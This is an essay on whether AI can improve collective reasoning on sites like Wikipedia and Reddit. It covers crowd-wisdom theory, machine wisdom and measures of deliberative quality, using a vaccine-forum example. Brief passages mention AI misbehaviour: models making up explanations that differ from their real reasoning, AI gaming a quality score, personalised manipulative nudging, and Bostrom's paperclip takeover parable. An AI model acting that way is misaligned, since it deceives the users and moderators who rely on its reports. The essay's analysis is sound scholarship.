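# Can AI Improve Collective Reasoning on the Web?

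## What does it mean for a crowd on the web to reason well?

People reason collectively on the web when large numbers of them, mostly strangers, form judgments through sites where they write, edit, rate, share, argue and check one another's claims. Volunteers on Wikipedia decide what an encyclopedia article should contain. Readers of Reddit, a discussion site, vote posts up or down, and the votes help determine what later readers see first. Programmers on Stack Overflow answer strangers' questions and rate the answers. None of these sites has an editor-in-chief directing the work. Researchers and companies have begun adding artificial intelligence to such sites in the hope that it will help people judge better. Whether they succeed depends on what counts as better judgment for a crowd.

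People use the phrase "wisdom of crowds" for three activities that work quite differently: averaging separate guesses, building something together, and talking a question through.

### Guessing, building and discussing

The standard example of averaging comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, threw out thirteen defective ones and kept 787. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported a median guess of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's own papers to correct the median to 1,208 lb and the true weight to 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, matched the true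 weight of 1,197 lb. The journalist James Surowiecki used that mean to open *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), the book that made the phrase famous.

Individual guessers did far worse, with half of them missing by about 35 lb or more. The average beat them because guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low, which cannot happen if everyone errs in the same direction. Galton noted that the setting was favourable because no speeches swayed the guessers, the entry fee kept jokers out, and the entrants included butchers and farmers. A correspondent, Perry-Coste (1907), objected in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* that the result reflected the judgement of experts, not of the people. Galton replied that so many entrants, some of them guessing so wildly, must have included plenty of amateurs, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this. It therefore remains unknown how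 much the crowd's accuracy depended on expertise.

Wikipedia editors respond to what earlier editors left rather than averaging separate drafts, and an editor who worked without knowing the existing text would wreck the article. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) use "wisdom of crowds" for a one-off aggregation of independent judgments, and "collective intelligence" for what grows out of coordinated work in which people adapt to one another.

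Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before they reach a judgment. Wikipedia also involves some deliberation, on the "talk pages" attached to its articles, where editors argue over wording and evidence. Deliberation depends on how people interact, which played no part in the guesses on Galton's cards. Cui and Yasseri describe research on small groups in which a group's general ability across many tasks depended only weakly on the average intelligence of its members or the intelligence of its smartest member. Groups did better when their members were socially perceptive and took roughly equal turns at speaking.

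### When numbers help

Surowiecki proposed four conditions for a wise crowd, which the philosopher Origgi (2008), in *Designing wisdom through the Web*, summarises:

- diversity of opinion: each person has some private information;
- independence: other people do not determine what each person thinks;
- decentralisation: people can draw on local knowledge;
- aggregation: some mechanism turns the individual judgments into a collective one.

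The ox contest meets these conditions fairly well. A butcher and a farmer know different things about cattle, each wrote a guess on a separate card, and Galton combined the guesses. The conditions guard against failures such as conformism and the information cascade, in which people copy earlier answers and add no information of their own.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how a group's size affects its chance of being right. His jury theorem applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Suppose that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. For an odd number *n* of voters, this probability is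 the sum of C(*n*,*k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. When *p* is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

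The assumption that voters are independent is the weak premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a secret ballot does not secure independence, because voters who never speak to each other still read the same witness reports, think in the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. Suppose, in an invented case, that the shared evidence is sound 75% of the time and misleading the other 25%. Each voter is right 60% of the time when the evidence is sound and 40% of the time when it misleads, which still averages to 55%, as before. But 101 of these voters produce a correct majority in only about 74% of cases. Adding voters cannot raise that figure above 75%, because a very large crowd is almost certain to be wrong when its evidence is misleading.

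In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that if voters tend to be competent across problems, though not on every problem, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off short of certainty. This claim is more modest than Condorcet's and more believable. On the web, a viral post or the first page of search results is a common cause of many people's judgments, and an AI system that millions of people consult would be another.

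Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that people should still talk to each other, even though talk can spread shared errors. In their version of the theorem, the evidence people share in discussion becomes part of the problem they all face, and good discussion makes each of them more likely to solve it. In the invented case, a discussion that exposed some of the misleading evidence would raise the 75% ceiling, and one that spread a rumour would lower it. The value of deliberation depends on whether it leaves people better informed or only makes their views more alike, so the theorem gives no general verdict on it.

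### Crowds without a director still have rules

A self-organising crowd produces its joint output through its members' own contributions and ratings, without central direction, but it can still have many rules. Rahwan (2016) notes in *Towards Scalable Governance* that contributors to question-and-answer sites often worked out the quality policies themselves, including votes on which questions matter and flags for bad content. On Wikipedia, enforcing such norms led to power structures like those of ordinary political systems.

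Origgi argues that these rules deserve the attention that people give to constitutions, because the way a site combines individual actions affects the result. She compares several. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and some votes count more than others. A link from Harvard's site to a personal homepage weighs far more than a link in the other direction. Prominent pages then attract still more links. On eBay, the auction site, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and some sellers make a string of very cheap sales just to collect good ratings. Wikipedia displays no score, but readers assume that an entry is worth reading if other editors have left it standing. PageRank works even if the people making the links don't cooperate or know that they are voting, whereas eBay's system would be useless if traders stopped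 rating.

Origgi concludes from this that the web is more valuable as a giant network of rankings than as a store of information. Nobody can check more than a small fraction of what is online, so people judge an item by how others have judged it, and rely on those judgments more when they are less certain. She calls this a "Reputation Age". She does not think it makes people gullible, but thinks it obliges them to know the biases of each ranking system, which is a lot to ask. In one survey she cites, 60% of users did not know that companies could pay for a place in search results. Search engines came under pressure to label these paid results only in 2002, when a US regulator called for it.

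Origgi also adds a fifth condition to Surowiecki's list, a rating device that lets people produce rankings and rely on earlier ones. Sites need ratings to cope with volume, but visible ratings weaken independence, another condition on the list, because each newcomer can see what everyone else thought. Rahwan reports evidence that slight manipulation of the first ratings can have lasting effects on the collective opinion.

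### Lanier's objection and the replies

In *Digital Maoism*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2006) argued that enthusiasm for such systems had got out of hand. He accepted that crowds guess well, for example at the number of jellybeans in a jar, but found the word "wisdom" misleading. He objected to the belief that the collective is all-wise, and to sites that hide the people behind the content. His example was popurls, a site that combined the results of other popularity-ranked sites. One day in May 2006, it featured a record in ice-cream eating, omitted a possible advance in diabetes treatment and gave little prominence to a serious earthquake in Java. He also argued that text loses part of its meaning when readers cannot tell who wrote it or in what context.

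Lanier then proposed that a collective is likely to be smart when it does not define its own questions, when a simple result such as a single number can show how good an answer is, and when individuals do much of the quality control on the information it receives. If any of these conditions fails, he wrote, the collective becomes unreliable or worse.

The essay drew more than a dozen replies. Shirky (2006), in *Responses to Jaron Lanier's essay*, answered that Wikipedia had never been a hive mind. A small group of participants designs and enforces its editorial policy through talk pages, article locks, votes on which articles to include, and mailing lists, and anonymous edits meet more suspicion than those of known contributors. Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, agreed with Lanier that an averaged view has no special merit. He thought the achievement was organising an enormous amount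 of labour. The law professor Yochai Benkler defended Google's ranking because it counts links, and somebody has to care enough to put a link on their own page. He wrote that this resembles a market price and has nothing to do with Mao. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff conceded more, writing that Wikipedia had replaced an academic elite with an elite of educated people who are comfortable with technology and have time to spare.

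Shirky is surely right about how Wikipedia works, but his description supports Lanier as much as it counts against him, since it shows individuals controlling quality. Lanier's other two conditions look too strict, because Wikipedia is useful even though its editors choose their own topics and no single number scores an article. Origgi and Lanier disagree about how useful it is, though both cite a comparison in *Nature* that put it about level with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Origgi thinks the comparison put to rest the fear that Wikipedia is dangerously slanted, while Lanier points out that it covered scientific topics that few people argue about. The comparison is not much of a guide to contested subjects, where most of the designs that use AI are meant to help.

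### Four standards of success

Part of this quarrel arose because the parties wanted different things from a crowd. A crowd's reasoning can be judged by at least four standards. Accuracy means that the crowd's conclusion matches the facts. Quality of reasons means that good evidence and sound argument support the conclusion, whether or not it is true. Mutual understanding means that people can describe an opponent's view, and why the opponent holds it, in terms the opponent would accept. Legitimacy means that the people affected by the outcome, including those who lose, have good reason to accept the procedure.

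Jury theorems concern only accuracy, and they apply only where there is a fact to get right. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the 2016 British referendum to illustrate the difficulty. Asking voters whether they prefer to remain in the European Union collects their preferences, but the question of whether membership is better for the country at least appears to have a correct answer. The ballot asked what the United Kingdom "should" do, and philosophers disagree about which kind of question that is. If no fact settles the matter, the crowd's reasoning can be judged only by the other three standards.

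A gain on one standard can be a loss on another. In his contest, Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low, but the mean happened to be more accurate. The conflict is sharper in voting. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that, for independent voters, the most accurate rule weights each person by competence, with negative weights for people who are wrong more often than right. A site could apply such a rule to its users' ratings without much protest, but a state that counted some citizens' ballots against the option they chose would give up political equality, and with it most people's grounds for accepting the result.

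A crowd's majority views on the reasons for a decision can also contradict its majority vote on the decision itself. Suppose a town should repair a road if and only if the road is important, the weather is suitable and the money is available. Three separate fifths of the residents each reject a different one of these conditions. Each condition then has 80% support, but only 40% of residents believe all three are met. The town would therefore approve the repair if it voted on each condition separately, but reject it if it voted on the repair directly. The vote counts alone don't determine which result the town should follow.

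Mutual understanding can make errors harder to correct. People who learn why their neighbours believe something false may become more tolerant of the falsehood without correcting it, and a discussion that rewards tact may lose the blunt objection that would have exposed a bad argument. Legitimacy usually takes time. Lanier praised elections and courts because their slowness smooths out sudden swings of opinion, but Rahwan points out that information goes stale quickly in a natural disaster, and a fair procedure that takes a week is then of little use.

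### The usual default, and where AI can enter

Most large social platforms pursue none of these standards directly. They usually default to engagement ranking, which orders a feed by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. A typical system estimates how likely each user is to take each of these actions on each post. It multiplies the probabilities by weights that the company has chosen, adds them up and shows the posts with the highest totals first. Platforms rank posts this way because advertising funds them and advertisers pay for attention.

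A plain sum of this kind gives a reply the same credit whether it corrects the post or insults the author. Benkler's defence of Google's ranking does not apply to engagement ranking, because a click or a pause takes the user almost no effort. One fair argument for engagement ranking is that behaviour can reveal tastes a questionnaire would miss. Origgi observes that people misreport their own tastes, like the listener who claims to love classical music but mostly plays something else. But behaviour reveals what holds people's attention, and a person can watch a quarrel to the end while wishing that the site had never shown it. Ranking by accuracy or understanding instead requires a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a value that nobody can measure directly, and choosing the proxy raises the conflict between standards again.

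AI can enter this arrangement in several places, and Cui and Yasseri expect its role to range from an assisting tool to a participating member of the group. Ranking is the oldest role, since machine learning already makes the predictions behind engagement feeds. Designers can have it predict something else, such as hostility, or whether people who usually disagree would both approve of a post. Large language models, AI systems trained on text that can write, summarise, classify and converse, make other roles possible. A model can draft a statement, based on the views of a divided group, that its members might all accept. It can coach someone in an argument by suggesting how to phrase a point before they post it. It can write fact-checks for a crowd of human raters to accept or reject. It can also argue, either by answering a user's claims in conversation or by joining a public thread as another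 participant.

These roles leave people with very different amounts of control. A group can vote down a drafted statement, raters can reject a fact-check, and a writer can ignore a coach's advice. But a reader rarely sees what a feed has left out, and nobody else is there to object when a chatbot persuades someone in a private conversation.

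## Can a machine be wise, or only help people to be?

The standards for a crowd's reasoning can conflict, so anyone who adds AI to a discussion site has to decide what goals the AI should pursue. AI researchers usually use "intelligence" to mean the ability to find effective means to a goal. Practical wisdom is the ability to judge well which goals to pursue in a particular situation, and how to pursue them. If machines could have practical wisdom, sites might leave some of the decision about goals to them. If they can't, people have to make that decision themselves, and AI can at most help them make it well.

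Suppose a school district requires measles vaccination for every child who joins a sports team and exempts only children with a medical reason. On the town's online forum, a thread about the rule reaches 300 comments in two days. Some parents call the objectors child-killers. Others repeat the false claim that the vaccine causes autism. Several ask why the school board held no public meeting. A father whose daughter reacted badly to an earlier injection angrily asks whether she will lose her place on the swimming team. The forum's volunteer moderator asks an AI assistant to calm the thread down.

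A merely capable assistant would treat calm as the goal and look for an efficient way to reach it. It might hide every comment that a classifier scores as hostile, post an accurate summary of the evidence on vaccine safety and lock the thread. This would stop the insults, but the summary would not address the objections of parents who dislike how the board made its decision, and the assistant might hide the father's question along with the abuse. The moderator asked for calm, but she may have wanted a discussion that the losing side could accept.

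### Can a machine deliberate about its goals?

According to one argument, an intelligent system cannot be wise because it can only look for ways to reach a goal that somebody gave it, while a wise agent can deliberate about the final goal of the domain it works in. In *Wisdom*, the philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai discusses a version of this argument about people, which he calls the Deliberation Objection. Tsai holds that wisdom is a kind of skill, namely expertise in living well. His opponents answer that skilled people, unlike wise ones, take the goal of their skill for granted. Aristotle, for example, thought that a doctor deliberates about how to heal but never about whether to heal.

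Tsai replies that an expert can and should deliberate about the end she pursues. If he is right, having only skill does not by itself prevent a machine from being wise. He has also argued that artificial wisdom is possible both in principle and in practice, in an article that Spence discusses in *Smart Machines and Wise Guys* (2023).

Whether the reply works depends on what it takes to deliberate about an end. A doctor with a dying patient may have to decide whether "health" now means a longer life or less pain. Making a vague end specific in this way is surely part of her expertise. She could also ask whether health is worth pursuing at all, but medicine won't help her answer that. If wisdom requires only that an agent make its ends specific, a machine might meet that requirement. The assistant could ask the moderator whether "calm" means fewer insults or fewer comments, and whether it matters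 if the objectors leave. If wisdom requires an agent to be able to reject its final end, most wise people would fail too. On Tsai's account, the end of wisdom is living well, and people decide what living well consists in but seldom whether to live well. The argument against machines seems to work only if the weaker requirement applies to people and the stronger one to machines.

So Tsai's reply rebuts the claim that skill and wisdom differ in kind, but it does much less to show that any existing system is wise. A language model that lists several meanings of "calm" may only be reproducing how people write about such problems. Tsai also rejects the Feedback Objection, which holds that skills improve through feedback and wisdom gets too little of it. That objection is harder to dismiss for an assistant on a web forum. The assistant's developers can measure within an hour whether the insults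 stopped, but the effect on the town's trust in its school board may take years to appear and may never reach the data they use to train the next version.

Spence contrasts Tsai with the philosophers Jason Swartwood and Valerie Tiberius, who report the view that no set of principles can capture what a wise person understands. On that view, people have to acquire wisdom through experience and reflection. This is a reason to doubt that a machine following a written code of conduct could be wise. It applies less clearly to a machine that learns from millions of examples, unless reading about other people's lives cannot replace personal experience.

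### Would a machine that questioned its goals ever act?

*Artificial Intelligence, Rationality, and the World Wide Web* raises the possibility that a machine able to meet the strict requirement and reject its final goals would find none of them defensible and stall. In the forum example, the thread should be calm so that parents can reason together, and they should reason together so that more of them accept the result. Each reason appeals to a further goal, which the system can also question. The reasons must go on for ever, return to a goal already mentioned, or stop at a goal with no reason behind it, so a system that acted only on goals it could fully defend would never act.

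Many writers on AI risk fear a system that would never revise its final goal because doing so would make the original goal harder to achieve. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parable of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips and kills everyone in its way.

Humans have no better answer to the chain of whys. Hunger, affection, habit and deadlines make them act before the questions run out. That explains why they don't stall, but it doesn't show that carrying on is reasonable. The philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) offers a justification in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. He argues that human reason aims at "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "about questions"), a state in which a person would still hold a judgment whichever of an appropriate range of questions came up. People need only seek this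 state weakly, by responding to questions when they arise. Trying to take on every question leads to scepticism and paralysis, so people set some aside in each practice. Scientists run experiments without first ruling out that an evil demon is deceiving them, and someone enjoying dinner with friends need not ask whether a better dinner is going on elsewhere.

A designer could give a machine similar limits, so the stalling argument doesn't prove that machines cannot be wise. It does leave the practical problem of who chooses which questions the machine may leave alone. People absorb their limits from families, professions and arguments with one another, and can dispute them later, whereas a company could set one assistant's limits for millions of users in an afternoon.

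Stalling can also be the right response. Johnson's group suggest that an AI might lean towards inaction when an action risks harm under any one of several conflicting norms. On the forum, this could mean leaving a doubtful comment up until the moderator has read it.

### How much judgment to leave to people

If the philosophical arguments leave machine wisdom possible but unproven, designers still have to decide how much judging a machine should do. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2017), in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, would leave the judging to people. She understands wisdom as moral or intellectual expertise combined with a habit of regulating oneself by one's values as a whole. She expects machine expertise, or a semblance of it, to look like an increasingly convenient substitute for human expertise. Automation used to create new work in which people could develop expertise, but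 she warns that current technical, political and economic conditions may prevent this. She concludes that the only acceptable use of AI and automation is to support the growth of human wisdom.

For the forum, this suggests an assistant that helps the moderator see what the parents disagree about and leaves the decision to her. People learn judgment through practice, which she won't get if she hands every quarrel to the assistant. But a parent whose comment she wrongly deletes has good reason to care more about fair decisions than about the moderator's development. Vallor's "only" also rules out useful tools such as spam filters, which make nobody wiser but do work few moderators would choose to do by hand. Vallor's claim is more convincing for the kinds of judgment people need to keep practicing, which surely include handling public disagreement.

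Jeste, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond artificial intelligence*, agree that only humans can truly be wise, because they think only humans have consciousness, autonomy, will and a grasp of other minds. They nevertheless want engineers to build machines that perform wise acts. Jeste is a psychiatrist, and the group start from the traits that psychologists measure in wise people:

- control of one's emotions;
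- empathy, compassion and altruism;
- self-reflection;
- a balance between decisiveness and acceptance of uncertainty and of diverse perspectives;
- the ability to give others good advice.

A wise system, in their view, would learn from its mistakes, consider several perspectives, act compassionately, and recognise emotions so it could help people manage them. On the forum, it would notice that the father is frightened for his daughter and answer him kindly. It might also suggest that a furious parent wait before posting.

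Much of this would be welcome, but the group's evidence comes from settings unlike a public argument. In one small trial, children with autism improved their social skills after wearing smart glasses (Google Glass) that gave them cues about other people's emotions. In another experiment, a robot tried to keep people in a good mood during a simulated wait. Nobody in either study had a grievance, as the parents who wanted a public meeting do. An assistant that calms those parents may help the school board more than it helps them.

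Jeste and colleagues also propose a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A human evaluator would question a person and a machine by text alone, for example about moral dilemmas, without knowing which was which. The machine would pass if the evaluator could not reliably tell them apart. This would measure how closely the machine resembles a person, who may not be wise. A language model trained on human writing could pass by imitation, and a system with much better judgment than the person could fail because the evaluator noticed the difference.

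Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, look for wisdom throughout the process of building and using a machine. They treat wisdom as a set of abilities that a person can have in one domain and lack in another, rather than as a perfection that almost nobody reaches. They put the most weight on breadth of knowledge and skill, and on awareness of one's own limits and those of the situation. A wise loan officer, for instance, knows that an algorithm may discriminate against minority applicants, and takes a second look when it rejects one.

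Their account of designers is more relevant to the forum. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. It soon produced racist and sexist posts, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Karlan and Allen call this a failure of practical wisdom at the design stage. Either the designers did not know what people write on Twitter, or they knew and did not consider how constant exposure to it would affect the chatbot.

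Karlan and Allen would therefore start work long before the vaccine thread. The assistant's designers would test it on old quarrels to find where it fails, for example when a parent quotes an insult to object to it. Programmers would make it explain its flags in terms a volunteer can follow, since she couldn't use a list of the network's numerical weights. The moderator would practise in a realistic setting where mistakes do no harm. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves open what the system should be for. A team could follow the advice closely and build a very reliable tool for keeping parents on the site. Karlan and Allen decline to say how much ethical content practical wisdom must have, though they want decision-makers to learn about the ethical issues their decisions raise.

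### A machine that asks questions

Koralus is more definite about the aim. He thinks that as AI spreads, people must choose between two dangers. Without its help they may become unable to cope with the number and complexity of their decisions, and with it they may end up living by someone else's priorities. He takes "nudges" as an early example of the second danger. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option open, as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. AI could fit a different nudge to each person, leaving people no shared experience to criticise. If the assistant showed every parent on the forum a different message, each chosen for its likely effect on that parent, the parents would have no common message to object to.

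His alternative is Socratic AI, which would ask questions to help people test their views. Koralus models it on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a subject and does not try to win them over to her view. Student and tutor may end up disagreeing, and both may have judgments that hold up under questioning. On the forum, the assistant might ask a supporter of the rule whether she would accept it for a milder disease, and an objector whether he would feel the same if his own child were too ill to be vaccinated. It might ask both whether they would mind the rule less if the board had held a meeting.

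Koralus connects this to decentralised truth-seeking. He argues that science and markets correct their errors because many people respond separately to what they find, and that a central system filtering everyone's decisions through one model of the world would weaken this error correction. He wants users to own and control their assistants, with strict privacy. The assistants would draw on "inquiry complexes", structured sets of questions that communities of truth-seekers have come to regard as important. Users could choose which communities' questions to adopt, and assistants would compete in a marketplace.

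This plan could leave false beliefs unchallenged. A group that shares false beliefs about vaccines has questions it considers important, such as who profits from vaccines, and questions it never raises, such as how many children measles used to kill. A parent could choose that group's inquiry complex and answer its questions every day without facing a serious challenge. Koralus acknowledges in a note that decentralisation guarantees neither openness to new ideas nor incentives that favour the truth. But having somebody decide which communities count as truth-seeking would restore some of the central control he wants to avoid.

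Questions can steer people too. Koralus admits that a tutor's own opinion guides which questions she raises, and that a sophist can look like a philosopher. He answers that the system must itself seek the truth, which makes it an "epistemic agent", something that pursues knowledge on its own account. This makes it harder to separate a machine that is wise from one that only helps people to be. Unlike a search engine, a Socratic tutor can help the father only if it judges what matters in his situation and which questions to leave out.

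### Knowing the limits of one's knowledge

A group led by the psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann thinks machines should learn that kind of judgment. They argue that wisdom serves to manage problems that calculation can't solve. These include problems where the values involved can't be put on a single scale, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or where the situation is unlike anything met before. The vaccine rule, for example, sets the safety of classmates against a parent's authority over a child's medical care, and no common unit measures both.

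People handle such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies: rules of thumb, stories about how one event will lead to another, and formal tools such as risk scores. These strategies often conflict. "Trust the experts" might lead the moderator to remove the objections, while "let everyone speak" would lead her to keep them. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, including knowing the limits of one's knowledge. In the group's account, wise reasoners use it to find the information a strategy needs, select a strategy when several conflict, and check the outcome for signs that the strategy has failed.

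An assistant that worked this way would recognise that it did not know how many measles cases the district had, or whether a past reaction counted as a medical reason, and would refer both questions to people who did. It would consider what might happen if the moderator locked the thread, including that the objectors might move to a private group where nobody corrected them. It would weigh the interests of children who cannot have the vaccine and of families who face exclusion. After hiding some comments, it would check whether nearly all of them came from one side.

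In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Johnson and colleagues describe language models' metacognition as rudimentary. Models could sort mathematical problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step led in the right direction. They also did well on tests of how to behave in fairly unambiguous situations. But they often invented an answer when they should have admitted ignorance, and they struggled to assess their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. Newer models may do better in some of these areas. Simple prompts already help somewhat. For example, asking a model "could you be wrong?" leads it to mention possible errors and biases.

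Existing tests of metacognition mostly measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 claims, about 80 of them are true. Such a test could show whether the assistant overstates the evidence about side effects, but not whether it gives reasonable weight to parental authority, because that question has no answer key.

Johnson and colleagues propose testing AI models by adapting the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. A model would receive a new and detailed social dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and human experts would score its reasoning against criteria fixed in advance. Other models could take over the scoring if their scores agreed with the experts'. The tests should include decisions an AI might have to make itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Even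 with these tests, they want AI to be introduced slowly, because no test can establish beforehand how wise it will be in practice.

Models may learn only to sound humble. Training usually rewards a model's output, so a model can learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without reasoning as that person would. Johnson and colleagues suggest rewarding a model only when it both names the right strategy and gives the right answer. But they also cite recent work in which models made up explanations that didn't match how they had reached their answers, so this reward might only produce more convincing explanations. They add that people may also make up their explanations. On one theory, human introspection is mostly invention after the fact, and the best anyone can hope for from a machine is a useful reconstruction.

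The essay *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* treats this gap between judgment and explanation as a reason not to pursue wisdom in machines, if wisdom means good intuition. For example, one part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo could list the moves it rated best but could not explain its ratings. The author worries about AI systems being wiser than people in this sense, and argues that AI should communicate its thought processes accurately.

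Much of this disagreement is about what "wise" means. Tsai holds that a wise person needs both the practical skill of living well and the skill of explaining it, so an unexplained intuition would not count as wisdom, however often it was right. His standard is the more useful one on a public forum. If the assistant recommends keeping the father's angry comment and hiding the reply beneath it, the moderator needs a reason she can give the other parents and they can dispute.

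## Whose values should the AI follow, and can they be written down?

The assistant on the town's vaccine forum can give the moderator reasons only if it has a standard for judging comments. Suppose she tells it to promote good discussion. Before software can act on that instruction, someone has to define good discussion, choose a proxy that a computer can measure, and build a system that increases it. Each step can lose part of what the moderator meant.

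### From a value to a number

The developers' definition of good discussion already favors one side. If they define it as people giving reasons and treating each other with respect, supporters of the vaccine rule may be satisfied, but the parents who wanted a public meeting may think no discussion is good unless the school board has to answer it.

A program cannot observe respect, so the developers need a proxy. They might count insults or use toxicity scores such as those from Google's Perspective API, but either measure would miss polite contempt. *Norm violations in online discourse* reports that users responding to moderation scenarios were fairly consistent about breaches of civility but disagreed widely about "epistemic" violations, which concern knowledge and evidence. Training a classifier requires clear labels, so designers will find it easier to target rudeness than bad evidence.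 Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that data-driven systems overemphasise measurable quantities and may neglect things like trust and solidarity.

Raising the proxy creates a further problem, described by Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

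This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose a comment's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If a comment scores 4 points above the mean, its expected quality is only 2 points above the mean, and the other 2 points are expected error. If it scores 8 points above the mean, the expected error is 4 points. A feed that shows only the highest-scoring comments therefore fills up with overrated ones. People also adapt to a score, like the eBay sellers who made cheap sales to collect good ratings, and a language model trained to raise the score could adapt much faster.

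### A written definition of good discussion

Political scientists have tried to write the definition down. The best-known result is the Discourse Quality Index. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) derived the index from the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, and that people should reach this agreement by giving and criticising reasons. Coders read a debate speech by speech and code only the parts that make a demand, meaning a proposal about what to decide. The index has seven components.

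| Component | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of particular groups | 2: the common good, as the greatest good of the greatest number or as help for the worst off |
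| Respect for groups | 0: only negative statements about the people a policy would help | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for others' demands | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them | 3: the speaker explicitly values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: no attempt at compromise | 2: a compromise proposal on the matter under debate |

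Two of the index's inventors tried it on a five-hour House of Commons debate about women's issues from February 1998. They separately coded the same 56 speeches and agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgments, but on only 73% of those about the level of justification. So at least the people who helped write the definition can apply it fairly consistently.

The final index covers only part of the definition. Habermas also requires sincerity, which Steenbergen and colleagues left out because nobody can observe a speaker's true preferences. When they combined the codes, they dropped participation and constructive politics because every speech had received the same code on each. They also dropped respect for others' demands, which correlated negatively with the other components in the nine speeches where they could compare them all. The main version of the index kept the level of justification, appeals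 to the common good and respect for groups. A speaker could get its top score of 6 while ignoring every counterargument. A second version included counterarguments but covered only ten speeches.

The three remaining components were closely correlated (0.79 on average) among politicians who had no reason to try to raise their scores. An AI system that coached people to raise their scores could destroy that pattern. One complete justification earns a 2 and two earn a 3, so the AI could raise the score of a decisive argument by adding a weak one. Steenbergen and colleagues designed the index to study debates, for instance to test whether better discourse leads to fairer policies rather than assume it does, so this problem is not a flaw in the index as a research tool.

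### Who scores well

On the vaccine forum, the father who asks whether his daughter will lose her place on the swimming team makes no demand, so coders would skip his comment. If he wrote "drop this rule, look what happened to my daughter", he would probably get a 1 for justification, because an illustration alone counts as an inferior reason. A parent who gave two clear arguments would get a 3, even if the father had told the board something it didn't know.

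Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, make this objection to AI tools in general. They argue that developers focus on rationality and civility, and reduce these to argument structures and verbal signs of rudeness that software can detect. Such tools risk excluding minority voices and favouring people with more access to education. They think removing bias from the training data would not be enough, because the harm also comes from how a tool interacts with existing social hierarchies. They call it "objectionable indifference" when designers ignore effects they can predict.

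Some evidence suggests that scores vary with class. In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) applied an updated version of the index to discussions among ordinary European citizens. They found that working-class members were less likely to contribute to a high standard of deliberation. These participants may have had less practice at formal argument, or the index may undervalue the way they argue. The scores can't settle which, because critics dispute the scoring itself. The study also found that participants changed their opinions more often when the discussions used rational justification. That is a good reason to keep justification in the definition, though it doesn't show that stories should count for less.

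The case against rewarding civility is stronger. Steenbergen and colleagues left politeness out of their standard codes and warned that it often reflects an institution's code of conduct more than genuine respect. A tool that searches for rude words measures politeness, so their warning applies to it too.

One remedy is to broaden the definition. In *Conceptualising and measuring deliberative quality*, Bitonti and Gherghina trace how theorists have moved towards more inclusive models, and note that the instruments for measuring deliberation differ in their normative assumptions. But broader definitions require more coding. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* describes even the original index as slow and costly to apply by hand, which limits most studies to a few thousand speeches.

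In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Puschmann and colleagues (2026) compared several language models whose trained weights anyone can download and chose the one with the best balance of predictive performance, size and efficiency. They had it score 64,223 comments from German-language discussion of climate change on X for rationality and civility, and for forms of communication that the classic definition leaves out, including emotion and storytelling. These added forms are hard to detect because they are often implicit and some are rare. If 3 comments in 100 contained a story, a program that always answered "no story" would be right 97% of the time but would find none of the stories.

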